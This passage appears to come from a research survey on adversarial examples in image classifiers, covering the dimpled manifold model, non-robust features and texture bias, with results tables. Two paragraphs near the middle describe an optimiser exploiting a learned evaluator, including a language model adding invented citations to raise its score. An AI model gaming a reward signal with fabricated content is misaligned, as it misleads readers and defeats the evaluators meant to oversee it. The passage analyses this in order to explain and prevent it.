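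The approximation is also crude. An ImageNet photograph lies 38.8 from its own reconstruction, 260 times the length of a successful attack, so the original is already far off the estimated manifold. The experiment can therefore compare directions but can't show whether an image has left the manifold. The number of dimensions, k, is also uncertain. The blog Mind the Manifold, in a review of the *exponential misalignment* paper, puts the images that people recognise as one class at only about 20 dimensions. Most of the 3,584 directions counted as on-manifold for ImageNet would then lead off it, and for a random subspace the expected ratio would rise from 6.5 to 87. Shamir and colleagues acknowledge that they may have overestimated k.

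Other approximations of the manifold give different results. *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples* built on-manifold attacks in two ways and found that they succeeded more often than off-manifold ones. What on-manifold changes look like seems to depend less on the method. When Shamir and colleagues attacked an 8 to make it a 2, the on-manifold part of the change darkened the strokes that close its two loops. *On-Manifold Projected Gradient Descent* (2023), which models the manifold differently, also produced changes that make sense in terms of the labels. A fair test needs data whose manifold is known exactly. *When adversarial examples are excusable* (2022) proposes Squiggles, a family of synthetic images for which a program can compute the true label anywhere on the manifold.

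The on-manifold errors that Stutz and colleagues found don't refute the dimpled manifold model either. These errors occur where the boundary crosses the manifold in the wrong place, while the model describes how closely the boundary follows the manifold elsewhere. But they do show that dimples can't explain every adversarial example.

*Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries* (2020) challenges the dimpled model more directly. In synthetic data where only one direction distinguished the classes, the boundary was much closer along that direction than along any other, and the paper argues that networks become invariant to everything else. The dimpled model predicts the opposite, that the boundary is closest along directions that contain no information about the class. Both accounts could be right if networks learn to ignore only the irrelevant directions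 in which the training data vary. The synthetic data varied in every direction, so there were no off-manifold directions in which dimples could form.

Yannic Kilcher, who explains machine-learning papers on YouTube, disagreed with the first version of the model in a June 2021 video and proposed a "stretchy feature model" instead. He also published code to replicate the paper's experiments. The first version's abstract stressed that attacks are perpendicular to the manifold, while the revised abstract leads with the two phases of training.

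### More directions than up and down

The three-dimensional example has only one direction off the plane, and some of the model's intuitions fail when there are thousands. If the boundary between two classes is a nearly flat sheet, an image is close to it in one direction, and every perpendicular direction runs alongside the sheet. A ten-class network has nine such sheets around an image, so at most nine mutually perpendicular directions could lead to a nearby boundary, but Paiton and colleagues found fifty. The boundary must therefore bend within the off-manifold directions, while the dimpled model describes only how it bends along the manifold.

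Shamir and colleagues expect training on noisy images to deepen the dimples, because noise is mostly off-manifold, but this expectation faces the same difficulty. It would hold in three dimensions, but with 3,000 off-manifold dimensions, only about 1/55 of the length of a random change points along the steep slope. Noise would therefore need a length of 2.7 to push a dimple 0.05 deeper, which helps explain why Sutton and colleagues gained so little robustness from training with noise.

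Shamir and colleagues leave open why adversarial examples transfer between networks, and hope that the shape of the data manifold, which the networks share, will help explain it. That shape determines which directions lead off the manifold, but not along which of them each network's output changes steeply.

### Deeper dimples

In the three-dimensional example, an attack during adversarial training might lower a cat to z = −0.1, as far below the boundary as the original cat was above it. The boundary then has to move below −0.1 for the network to label both versions "cat". Shamir and colleagues conclude that adversarial training mainly deepens the dimples and leaves the clinging phase almost unchanged. They expect it to be harder than ordinary training because deeper dimples take more training to form. They also expect the resulting network to be less accurate, because the boundary has to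 turn more sharply and may miss small clusters.

The example also illustrates their explanation of why attacks on robust networks partly resemble the target class. As long as the dimples are shallower than 1/π (about 0.32), the shortest path from a cat image to the boundary is straight down. At a depth of 0.5, the nearest point of the boundary is 0.42 away, 0.34 along the plane towards the guacamole and 0.25 downwards. The movement along the plane makes the change look partly like guacamole.

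Paiton and colleagues found that adversarial training moves the boundary away from images but flattens it, which supports only part of this account. Making a dimple twice as deep without widening it would double the curvature at its bottom. Their measurements covered adversarial directions and the whole input space, so they could have missed sharper turns along the manifold. Still, it seems safer to say that adversarial training deepens the dimples than to say it also makes them more sharply curved.

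Shamir and colleagues apply the same geometry to the puzzling result that a network trained only on adversarial images with the wrong labels can still classify ordinary images. In the example, the attacked cats lie at −0.1 with the label "guacamole", and the attacked guacamole lies at 0.1 with the label "cat". If a new network's boundary clings to these shifted points and then forms dimples of 0.05, it ends up at −0.05, below the original cats, and at 0.05, above the original guacamole, as the first network's boundary did. They present this account as compatible with the rival explanation based on non-robust features.

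### What depth protects

If the dimpled manifold model is right, lower test error will not remove adversarial inputs. Test error depends on where the boundary crosses the manifold, and a network can place every crossing correctly while its dimples stay 0.05 deep. More data of the same kind improves the crossings but does nothing to deepen the dimples.

To resist every change of size ε, a network needs dimples at least ε deep. Standard image datasets have room for dimples of that depth, because their classes mostly lie several times the usual ε apart. But the dimples only guarantee resistance to changes up to their depth, so an attacker allowed to move an image by 2ε can still cross a boundary that lies 1.5ε away.

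For an evaluator, the score's behaviour beyond that depth matters most. Suppose the score in the example, cos(πx) + 20z, is meant to measure quality instead of telling cats from guacamole, and the true quality is cos(πx). On the plane the two agree, with values between −1 and 1. An optimiser that can raise z to 10 gets a score of up to 201 for an input whose true quality is at most 1. Adversarial training that deepens the dimples to 0.2 reduces the slope from 20 to 5 near the plane. If the slope stays at 5 further out, the same optimiser still reaches 51. The training doesn't prevent the slope from returning to 20 there, because none of the training examples lie that far out.

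## Non-robust features: real patterns that people do not use

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that the directions that fool a network carry information about the class, contrary to the dimpled manifold model. They claim that photographs contain faint patterns that predict the label in new images as well as in the training set. People don't use these patterns, but nothing in training for accuracy alone stops a network from using them. If an attacker reverses them, the picture looks the same to a person, but much of the evidence the network relies on now points to another class.

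### Useful features and robustly useful ones

Take two classes with labels y = 1 and y = −1. Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function f that turns an input into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the data. A feature is ρ-useful, for some ρ above zero, if

E[ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ,

where E is the average over the data. Its sign then tends to match the label. The feature is γ-robustly useful, for some γ above zero, if the match survives the worst change δ that an attacker may make to each input:

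E[ min over δ of y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ.

A useful feature is non-robust if this fails even for γ = 0. An attacker can then make the feature correlate, on average, with the wrong label.

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018) gives an example with both kinds of feature, shown here with convenient numbers. Each input has one strong coordinate, which equals the label y 95% of the time and −y otherwise. It also has 10,000 weak coordinates, each equal to 0.03y plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1. A single weak coordinate predicts the label correctly only 51% of the time. But averaging all of them keeps the 0.03y and reduces the noise's standard deviation to 0.01, so the sign of the average is almost always right.

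| | Strong coordinate | Average of the weak coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when used alone | 95% | 99.9% |
| Usefulness, E[y·f(x)] | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Usefulness after changes of up to 0.06 per coordinate | 0.84 | −0.95 |
| Accuracy after the same changes | 95% | 0.1% |

The most accurate classifier uses both features and is right 99.95% of the time, but the attack cuts its accuracy to below 1%. A classifier that uses only the strong coordinate is right 95% of the time with or without the attack. Ordinary training optimizes only for accuracy, so it favours the vulnerable classifier. For its own version of the example, the 2018 paper proves that a support vector machine reaches at least 99% accuracy on normal data and at most 1% under attack. It also proves that adversarial training gives the weak coordinates zero weight.

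As in the linear explanation, many small changes add up. But here each small weight improves accuracy, while in the linear explanation the small weights could be useless.

### Removing the faint patterns from the training images

Nobody can list the features in a photograph, so Ilyas and colleagues used a trained network to select them. They trained a classifier on CIFAR-10 with adversarial training, using changes of Euclidean length up to 0.5, or a little over two brightness steps per pixel value if spread evenly. Then, for each training image, they picked another image at random and adjusted its pixels over 1,000 steps until its activations in the network's last hidden layer were similar to the training image's. They gave the adjusted image the training image's label. Because the starting image was picked without regard to that label, any pattern that the network did not use should no longer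 predict the label.

They then trained a new network on these images in the ordinary way and tested it on normal photographs. As a control, they built another set of images using an ordinarily trained network instead of the robust one.

| Training method and images | Accuracy on normal images | Under attacks of length 0.25 | Under attacks of length 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, original images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
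| Adversarial training, original images | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Ordinary training, images built with the robust network | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Ordinary training, images built with the ordinary network | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

Changing only the data raised accuracy under the weaker attack from 4.49% to 48.20%, so patterns in the data are a cause of vulnerability in networks with ordinary training. The experiment doesn't establish that they are the only cause, because the new network had only about three fifths of the robust network's accuracy under the weaker attack and less than a third under the stronger one.

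Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, repeated the test with AutoAttack, a more reliable combination of several attacks. Under attacks of length 0.5, accuracy was 18.9%, close to the original figure. When they instead allowed changes of 4/255 per pixel value, one network's accuracy was 12.4%, and they concluded that the "robust" images give little robustness. That conclusion is a little harsh, because changing every pixel value by 4/255 gives a total length of 0.87, a larger attack than 0.5. Their results from training networks on such images without labels are more damaging. Under attack, the worst of the four methods they compared reached only 0.23% accuracy.

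### Training on the attacker's labels

The better-known experiment in the 2019 paper keeps only the faint patterns. Ilyas and colleagues altered each training image, by a length of at most 0.5, so that an ordinary classifier would assign it to some other class, and then labelled the image with that class. To a person, the resulting training set looks like ordinary photographs with wrong labels.

When they chose the new classes at random, a network trained only on these images correctly classified 63.3% of normal test images. In another version, the new class was always the next in the list, so every altered bird was labeled "cat" and every altered dog "frog". A network trained on this set correctly classified 43.7% of normal images, while guessing would give 10%. If it had learned the visible shapes, it would have called a normal bird a cat and got almost everything wrong. On a set of ImageNet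 animals sorted into nine groups, accuracy was 87.9% with random classes and 64.4% with the next class in the list.

The example with weak and strong coordinates shows how this can happen. Suppose the attacker shifts every weak coordinate by 0.06 towards the opposite class and swaps the label. The average of the weak coordinates now agrees with the new label, while the strong coordinate contradicts it 95% of the time. The best classifier for this altered data therefore gives the strong coordinate a negative weight. This classifier is still right on 99.4% of normal inputs, because the weak coordinates together outweigh the strong one.

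This account also explains transfer, which the leftover weights and dimples accounts do not. Networks trained on different samples of the same kind of data should learn the same predictive patterns, so an attack that reverses a pattern for one network should also fool the others. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the fixed-label images, which they had built with a ResNet-50. The better a design then did on normal test images, the more often attacks on the ResNet-50 also fooled normally trained networks of that design. This result matches a specific prediction of the account, though five designs are a small sample.

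### Errors as well as features

*Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019), one of several replies published in the journal Distill in August 2019, found a flaw in the version with random labels. The visible patterns start out unrelated to the new labels, so even a slight push from the attack gives them a small correlation with the right answer. Goh trained a linear classifier on the altered images using only ten provably robust features, and it got 23.5% of normal images right. With fixed labels, the same method got 6.81%, which is worse than guessing. Some of the 63.3% accuracy with random labels therefore comes from robust patterns, but the flaw does not affect the 43.7% with fixed labels.

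Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, questioned whether the altered pixels mattered. Wallace trained a network briefly, to 63.1% test accuracy, and collected the 18,768 training images it misclassified. A new network trained only on those unaltered images, with the first network's wrong answers as labels, reached 49.7% accuracy on the test set. In another experiment, a digit classifier labelled pictures of clothing as digits, and a new network trained on those pictures and labels correctly classified 91% of real digits. Wallace concluded that training on a network's answers transfers what it has learned even when the answers are wrong, a process known as distillation.

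In *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019), the original team accepted the comparison to distillation but denied that it counted against them. A mediocre network might call a horse on grass a "frog" because frogs often appear against green backgrounds. A new network trained on that label learns to associate green with frogs, which helps it recognize real frogs. On this view, distillation passes on features, and it can produce an accurate network only if those features are useful.

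The most important reply came from Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, who built adversarial images that carry no useful pattern. The usual attack changes an image x so as to lower the loss L(f, x, t) of the attacked network f for the target class t. Nakkiran added a second term and minimised

L(f, x, t) + average over i of L(fᵢ, x, y),

where the fᵢ are ten other networks trained on the same task and y is the correct class. The search therefore looks for changes that fool f but leave the other ten correct. With changes of up to 8/255 per pixel value, it fooled the attacked network 98.6% of the time, nearly as often as the usual attack. But it fooled a freshly trained network only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for the usual attack.

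Nakkiran then repeated the fixed-label experiment with these images. The new network classified only 2.5% of normal images correctly, compared with 23.7% when the training images came from the usual attack. It assigned 75.9% of normal images to the next class in the list, as one would expect if it had learned the visible shapes with the wrong labels. This also partly answers Wallace, because the labels again matched the first network's predictions, yet the new network did not gain the first one's ability to classify normal images.

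Nakkiran also trained a network that was vulnerable even though its data contained no fragile patterns. The images were entirely black or entirely white, apart from slight pixel noise, and 10% had the wrong label. With pixel values running from −1 to 1, a simple linear classifier can withstand changes of up to 0.9 on this task. Nakkiran trained a ResNet-18 until it fitted 99.9% of 10,000 such images, including those with wrong labels, and changes of 0.01 were then enough to make it misclassify images. The same network had been robust after one pass through the data. The vulnerability came from overfitting, as it did when Tanay and Griffin mixed static into their training images.

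Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had never claimed that *all* adversarial examples come from useful features. They had argued that correcting a network's errors would still leave some adversarial examples. They also pointed out that Nakkiran's images do not transfer and that networks learn nothing useful from them, which supports their link between transfer and useful features. Both points are fair, but Nakkiran's search found pure errors for almost every image, so removing a network's non-robust features could still leave it with adversarial inputs.

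Another objection, from Nakkiran, is that the definition of a non-robust feature is empty, because every robust feature has a non-robust twin that agrees with it on all real data. The dimpled score cos(πx) + 20z is such a twin of cos(πx), although z reveals nothing about the class. Ilyas and colleagues admit that their formulas allow such twins but argue that the fixed-label experiment rules them out. An attack on the twin would change only z, so a network trained on the attacked images should associate cos(πx) with the wrong label and fail on normal images. But the dimpled manifold model offers another explanation for the network's accuracy on normal images, so the experiment is less decisive than they suggest.

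### Patterns that only some training methods pick up

Li and colleagues tested whether non-robust features are useful outside ordinary supervised training. They built images as the 2019 paper did and trained networks on them with three methods that need no labels: matching different versions of the same picture (contrastive learning), filling in hidden patches, and removing noise. They then trained a linear classifier on each network's internal representation and divided its accuracy by the accuracy obtained with the original images. On CIFAR-10, the lowest ratio across all methods, including supervised training, was 0.791 for robust features and 0.307 for non-robust ones.

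Attacks computed on one supervised network also worked well on supervised networks of other designs, but poorly on networks trained by a different method, even when the design was the same. So sharing data is not enough for attacks to transfer well. The networks must also learn from the data in a similar way.

Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts rather than real features, and they compare them to a backdoor, a meaningless mark that someone adds to training images so that networks associate it with a class. The comparison goes too far, because the patterns in the fixed-label experiment helped to classify normal test images, which a backdoor mark cannot do because it does not occur in them. A network trained to fill in hidden patches also gains little from representing a faint pattern, even one that predicts the label well. The 2019 paper claimed only that non-robust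 features are useful for predicting labels, not that they are useful for many purposes.

Lai, Dong and Jin (2023), in *On the Computational Entanglement of Distant Features in Adversarial Machine Learning*, describe the debate over non-robust features as ongoing.

### Would an ideal classifier be vulnerable?

If fragile patterns really predict the label, even an optimal classifier should be easy to fool. Ilyas and colleagues analyzed this for two normally distributed classes with opposite means and the same variances. In this setting, the optimal classifier weights each independent coordinate by its mean divided by its variance.

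Suppose coordinate x has means of ±1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, while coordinate z has means of ±0.02 and a standard deviation of 0.005. The optimal weights are 4 for x and 800 for z. This classifier makes about four errors in a million, but moving an average member of either class by 0.025 is enough to reach the decision boundary. Unlike in the tilting example, where z was unrelated to the class, z is the better predictor here, so an accurate learner would keep using it no matter how much data it had.

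Adversarial training, in this model, amounts to pretending that the data are noisier than they are. It replaces each variance v with

v/2 + 1/λ + √(v/λ + v²/4),

where λ falls as the permitted attack grows. With 1/λ = 0.01, the weights become 3.7 for x and 1.9 for z. An average input is now 0.90 from the boundary, 36 times as far as before, but accuracy drops to 97.8%.

Richardson and Weiss (2020), in *A Bayes-Optimal View on Adversarial Examples*, studied the question with realistic images. They fitted a statistical model to the photographs of each class and drew new images from the models, producing twelve datasets of faces and three of digits. Because they knew the exact probability of every image under both models, they could compute the optimal classifier, which picks the more probable class.

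They proved that this classifier is robust under certain symmetry conditions. If each class lies close to a set of flat sheets, with the same small amount of noise around every sheet and the same spread along it, the classifier withstands almost any change shorter than half the smallest distance between sheets of different classes. This guarantee doesn't depend on the number of input dimensions, but it is weak when that distance is small. The 10,000 weak coordinates in the earlier example meet the simplest version of the conditions, but the class averages are only 6 apart, so the guarantee covers only changes shorter than 3, or 0.03 per coordinate if the change is spread evenly.

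The optimal classifier is vulnerable when one class varies far less than the other in some direction. Suppose a property t has a mean of 0 in both classes but a standard deviation of 0.001 in class A and 1 in class B. Near t = 0, class A is about 1,000 times as probable, but B becomes more probable once t is more than 0.0037 from zero. A tiny change in t can therefore move practically any member of A across the boundary. In the symmetric dataset of male and female faces, fooling the optimal classifier took changes with an average length of 3.3, which visibly altered the face. In an asymmetric version, the average was 0.9, and people could hardly see the difference.

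Whether such a classifier is wrong about the altered face depends on the standard. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) uses the altered input's true label as the standard. By that standard, an optimal classifier has no adversarial examples if the data fill the whole input space, but if they don't, it can have them in the regions without data. Richardson and Weiss count any small change that alters the classifier's answer as adversarial. An input with t = 0.004 is more likely to come from class B, so the classifier is right about the data when it answers B, even if a person would still say A.

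Richardson and Weiss then trained convolutional networks on all fifteen symmetric datasets, where a robust and almost perfectly accurate classifier was known to exist. Every network was accurate, and every one was vulnerable. The average changes needed to fool four classifiers that tell smiling from unsmiling faces were:

| Classifier | Length of change |
|---|---|
| Optimal classifier | 3.14 |
| Support vector machine with radial basis functions | 2.23 |
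| Convolutional network | 0.86 |
| Linear support vector machine | 0.58 |

Making the networks wider or deeper did not help, and neither did training them on up to a million images. A support vector machine found a fairly robust solution from the same data, so the problem is how the networks learn.

These datasets do not show how much of the weakness in ordinary photo classifiers comes from real patterns. The generated images are somewhat blurred, and Richardson and Weiss deliberately made the faint noise around the sheets equal in both classes, so the images may lack the patterns that Ilyas and colleagues describe. On real CIFAR-10 photographs, the radial basis machine was again harder to fool than the convolutional network, but it was also about 7% less accurate. Part of that gap may come from ignoring fragile but useful patterns, although Richardson and Weiss made little effort to tune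 the machine. Most plausibly, both causes operate at once, as Nakkiran argued.

### Telling a network which patterns count

In the example with weak and strong coordinates, a classifier can get from 95% to 99.95% accuracy only by relying on the weak ones. Where real data are like this, reducing test error makes a classifier more vulnerable. That would fit the 2018 comparison in which more accurate ImageNet classifiers tended to be easier to fool. More data of the same kind would not help, because the same patterns would predict the labels there too.

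A classifier with near-optimal accuracy can also be vulnerable even when the optimal classifier is robust. *Understanding and Quantifying Adversarial Examples Existence in Linear Classification* (2019) analyses linear classifiers whose weights point at an angle θ from the optimal direction. As θ shrinks, the error rate approaches the best possible. But to be robust by the paper's strictest measure of vulnerability, a classifier needs θ to be much smaller than 1/√d, where d is the number of input dimensions. In 10,000 dimensions, that is well under one degree.

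If Ilyas and colleagues are right, developers have to add information that the labels don't contain about which patterns the network may use. Adversarial training does this crudely, by penalizing the network for relying on any pattern that a change of size ε can reverse. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, it lowered ordinary accuracy by 4.4 percentage points. Theszie of the drop varies with the data. *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* (Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues, 2020) finds that for normally distributed classes, the drop is larger when one class is much more common than the other. *A Notion of Uniqueness for the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (2024) shows that several classifiers can be equally good under attack and still differ in ordinary accuracy, so choosing carefully among them could make the drop smaller.

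An evaluator trained on human ratings can likewise learn patterns that predict a high rating but don't make an answer good. Suppose good answers contain four citations on average and poor ones only one, because careful writers check their facts and also cite them. Counting citations then helps the evaluator predict ratings, even on new answers. But a language model trained against that evaluator can add forty invented citations, which raises the score and makes the answer worse. This pattern is easy to see, unlike the faint ones in photographs, and an optimiser can exploit it without keeping its changes small.

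Collecting more ratings of ordinary answers would not help, because citations and quality are correlated in those answers. Ratings of poor answers with many citations would help, provided the raters notice that the citations are false. If the false citations impress the raters too, the evaluator is predicting its training signal correctly, but the signal is wrong. A commenter on the forum post *Ironing Out the Squiggles* raises this worry about asking people directly for training labels, since human judgement may also have adversarial examples. If raters are fooled, developers would need evidence that does not depend on the raters' impression, such as a check that each cited source exists and supports the claim.

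## Texture bias: relying on surface pattern instead of shape

Ilyas and colleagues defined non-robust features by what an attacker can do to them, so the definition doesn't specify what they look like. Surface texture is an obvious candidate, because fur, feathers and brickwork help to predict what an object is and consist largely of fine detail that a small change could alter. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) tested whether image classifiers depend on texture more than people do.

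### A cat with an elephant's skin

They started with 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds and 48 pictures of textures, such as elephant skin or a mass of bottles. A style-transfer program, which repaints one picture with the surface pattern of another, combined these into 1,280 images. In all but 80, the shape belonged to one class and the texture to another. The four networks in the study had classified every original picture correctly, so they could recognize both the objects and the textures.

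Ten people saw each image for a fraction of a second and chose one of 16 categories, and the networks classified the same images. The shape bias counts only answers that match one of the two cues:

shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers).

People scored 95.9%, while AlexNet scored 42.9%, GoogLeNet 31.2%, ResNet-50 22.1% and VGG-16 17.2%. ResNet-50 assigned 64% probability to "Indian elephant" when shown an image of a cat with an elephant's skin. Other participants still showed a substantial shape bias when told to ignore the shape and name the texture.

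The score excludes the many answers that match neither the shape nor the texture. *The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs* (Chen, Agarwal and Nguyen, 2020) repeated the test on six networks, and each gave a shape or texture answer for only 56% to 73% of the images. Its AlexNet had a shape bias of 26% instead of 43%, so the score can differ considerably between two versions of the same design.

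### Training on repainted photographs

Geirhos and colleagues suspected that the bias came from the training images. A network limited to patches of 9 by 9 pixels, too small to show a whole object, still had the right label among its top five guesses for 70% of ImageNet photographs. If local patterns are enough to do well, training does little to make a network learn anything else.

To remove this option, they repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer predicted the label. The small-patch network reached 10% accuracy on these images. An ordinary ResNet-50 trained on them reached 79%, and its shape bias rose from 22% to 81%. Since the architecture was the same, the original ResNet-50's texture bias must have come mainly from its training data.

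The paper's full title adds that more shape bias improves robustness, meaning robustness to corruptions such as noise, fog and compression, which aren't designed to fool a particular network. In the first set of tests, the network trained on repainted images did better on images with random noise, low contrast and several other distortions, but worse on blurred images. Geirhos and colleagues also used ImageNet-C, a benchmark of 15 corruptions. The table gives some of the error scores for ResNet-50, where lower is better.

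| Corruption | Trained on photographs | Trained on repainted images | Trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 79.8 | 71.2 | 66.2 |
| Low contrast | 71.4 | 63.6 | 66.4 |
| Defocus blur | 74.7 | 88.8 | 69.6 |
| Zoom blur | 79.9 | 90.9 | 80.5 |
| Brightness | 56.6 | 79.0 | 57.8 |
| JPEG compression | 76.8 | 89.3 | 69.7 |
| Average of all 15 | 76.7 | 77.3 | 69.3 |

Training on both ordinary and repainted images improved 13 of the 15 corruption scores. But the network trained only on repainted images, the one with the 81% shape bias, did slightly worse on average than the ordinary network. It did better on ten corruptions and worse on five. This suggests that something other than shape bias produced the gains.

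In *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?*, Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2021) tested whether shape bias itself makes networks robust by training them on edge maps, which keep an object's contours and discard its texture. This raised the number of shape answers on 400 cue-conflict images from 63 to 155, slightly more than the 144 achieved with repainted images, but it did not consistently make the networks more robust to corruptions. The most robust networks were trained on repainted edge maps blended with the original photographs. Blending restored the texture and greatly reduced the shape bias. Mummadi and colleagues concluded that the variety of styles in the training images makes the network robust and that shape bias is a by-product.

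Neither study tested changes chosen to fool the network, so the corruption results cannot show whether texture bias causes adversarial examples.

### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) dispute the original finding in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*. They point out that the "textures" in the cue-conflict images include recognisable parts of objects, such as pieces of a chair. The texture also covers both the object and the background, so it fills more of the image. The human participants answered by clicking on icons that showed each category's outline, which may have steered them towards shape.

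In their own test, they removed one cue at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. They cut each image into a 3×3 grid and shuffled the pieces to disrupt its overall shape, or used a 6×6 grid to disrupt local shapes too. They suppressed texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but largely preserves edges, and suppressed colour by converting the image to grey. Twenty people took the same test, choosing from a list of words instead of icons. The table gives accuracy as a percentage of accuracy on the unaltered images. CLIP is a vision-language model trained to match images with their captions. A vision transformer is a newer design that can relate distant parts of an image from its first layers.

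| | 3×3 shuffle | 6×6 shuffle | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| Vision transformer | 93.0 | 63.6 | 92.1 | 97.7 |
| CLIP | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that ordinary convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape. But their comparison favours that conclusion because, by their own combined measures, the smoothing filter left about 52% of the texture while the 6×6 shuffle left about 18% of the shape. Stronger smoothing might have reduced the networks' accuracy much more. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that neither method removes a cue completely and that shuffling adds artificial edges between the pieces.

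Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a texture. Geirhos and colleagues included any region with uniform statistics, even a mass of bottles. A network that recognises single bottles in it is using local shape, but the cue-conflict test counts its answer as texture. The two studies agree that ordinary training does not make a network depend much on the overall arrangement of an object. The basic ResNet-50 kept 83% of its accuracy when its images were cut into nine pieces and shuffled.

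They also agree that the preference can change. Modern training methods more than doubled the accuracy that ResNet-50 kept after the 6×6 shuffle. When Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on medical images, it relied more on colour, and when they trained it on aerial and satellite images, it relied more on texture.

### How texture could make small changes effective

Texture could work like the many weak coordinates in the earlier example of non-robust features. A single patch of fur may reveal little about the class, but a network can average the evidence from hundreds of patches. An attacker can reverse that average by changing every patch slightly.

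Changing an outline is harder than changing a texture, because to move an object's edge, the attacker has to change the pixels beside it by the full contrast between object and background. A contrast of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1 is about 32 times as large as 4/255, a common limit on how much an attack may change each pixel. A network that judged objects by their outlines should therefore be safe from small changes.

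This argument applies only to the outline people see. A network computes its own estimate of the shape, and a small change to the image can distort that estimate without altering the visible outline. Handwritten digits have almost no texture, yet Szegedy and colleagues fooled every network they trained on them. Adversarial inputs can therefore exist without texture bias, although the bias could still make photographs easier to attack.

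### Do attack-resistant networks prefer shape?

Adversarial training makes networks rely more on shape. Chen and colleagues trained AlexNet, GoogLeNet and ResNet-50 on attacks with a Euclidean length of up to 3, and the average shape bias rose from 25% to 67%. For ResNet-50, it rose from 22% to 70%. That network's accuracy under attack rose from 0.35% to 36%, while its accuracy on ordinary images fell from 76% to 58%. Compared with the ordinary ResNet-50, the adversarially trained one recognised more plain silhouettes (22% versus 4%) but did worse on images with shuffled pieces.

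The extra shape bias did not make the networks generally more robust to corruptions. On ImageNet-C images whose originals both versions of a network had classified correctly, average accuracy fell from 57% to 49% for ResNet-50 and from 58% to 39% for GoogLeNet, and improved only for AlexNet.

Chen and colleagues attribute the resistance partly to smoother filters, which block fine, pixel-level noise. Smoother filters would also blur fine texture, so they could increase both resistance and shape bias without one causing the other. The evidence is mixed, since filters were much smoother on average in the resistant AlexNet and GoogLeNet but slightly rougher in ResNet-50. Individual hidden units did not become shape detectors, and many came to respond to simpler patterns, such as colours and textures.

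Earlier results help distinguish resistance from texture reliance. Zhang and Zhu (2019), in *Interpreting Adversarially Trained Convolutional Neural Networks*, trained ResNet-18 networks on attacks of different strengths and tested them on repainted images. The table shows some of their results for Tiny ImageNet, a smaller collection with 200 classes. The last column covers only images that the network had classified correctly before repainting.

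| Training | Accuracy on ordinary images | Accuracy under attack | Accuracy on repainted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 72.0% | 0.01% | 7.3% |
| Ordinary, deliberately underfitted | 60% | 0.01% | 7.2% |
| On the weakest many-step attacks | 69.4% | 0.18% | 18.3% |
| On the strongest many-step attacks | 54.4% | 14.3% | 18.8% |
| On single-step attacks | 63.4% | 0.13% | 20.2% |

The underfitted network shows that lower accuracy on ordinary images does not explain the improvement on repainted ones. But the other rows seem to weaken Zhang and Zhu's suggestion that shape partly explains the resistance. Training on weak or single-step attacks improved accuracy on repainted images as much as training on strong ones did, yet gave almost no resistance to the test attack. A network can therefore lose much of its dependence on texture and still fail under an attack that one trained on strong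 attacks sometimes withstands. The networks that failed might still have withstood smaller attacks.

### Do shape-biased networks resist attack?

If texture bias were the main cause of adversarial examples, any method that made networks prefer shape should also make them hard to fool. In *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, Gavrikov and Keuper (2024) compared 48 versions of ResNet-50 that differed only in their training. Some were trained on repainted images, some on adversarial examples, and others with various kinds of data augmentation (altered copies of the training images). Keeping the design fixed matters because designs can differ in both shape bias and robustness for unrelated reasons.

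Shape bias did not reliably predict how well these networks classified attacked images, corrupted images and unusual images such as sketches. Among the adversarially trained networks, resistance to attack peaked at a shape bias of about 0.5, far below the human score, and fell on either side. Networks with a stronger shape bias were also less accurate on ordinary ImageNet photographs, with no major exceptions. Texture evidently helps to classify these photographs, so a developer who trains only for accuracy has a reason to keep the network's reliance on it.

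Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues (2023) tested 76 networks in *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness*. Most had a shape bias of only 0.1 to 0.2, but vision transformers and some very large convolutional networks scored clearly higher. Most of the 76 resisted attack poorly, and the exceptions were networks with strong adversarial training. The attack could change each pixel value by 0.1, or about 25 brightness steps, which is enough to hide differences that a weaker attack might reveal. The paper also gives no separate attack results for transformers, so its data show only that higher shape scores did not bring a visible jump in resistance.

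*Clarifying Myths About the Relationship Between Shape Bias, Accuracy, and Robustness* (2024) reports that data augmentation affects shape bias much more than the type of network does, and treats the claim that shape bias improves robustness as unproven. Of the models Burgert and colleagues tested, CLIP behaved most like people, but they did not test it on adversarial examples, so its tolerance of smoothed or shuffled images is no evidence that it would withstand changes chosen to fool it.

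Subramanian and colleagues also measured which levels of detail each network uses, by adding noise at one level at a time. People rely on a narrow band of medium detail, while networks use a band two to four times as wide. Across all the networks, those with narrower bands had more shape bias, but among the adversarially trained networks, those with wider bands were more resistant to attack. This is evidence against shape bias and resistance having a common source in this band, since both should then have increased as it narrowed.

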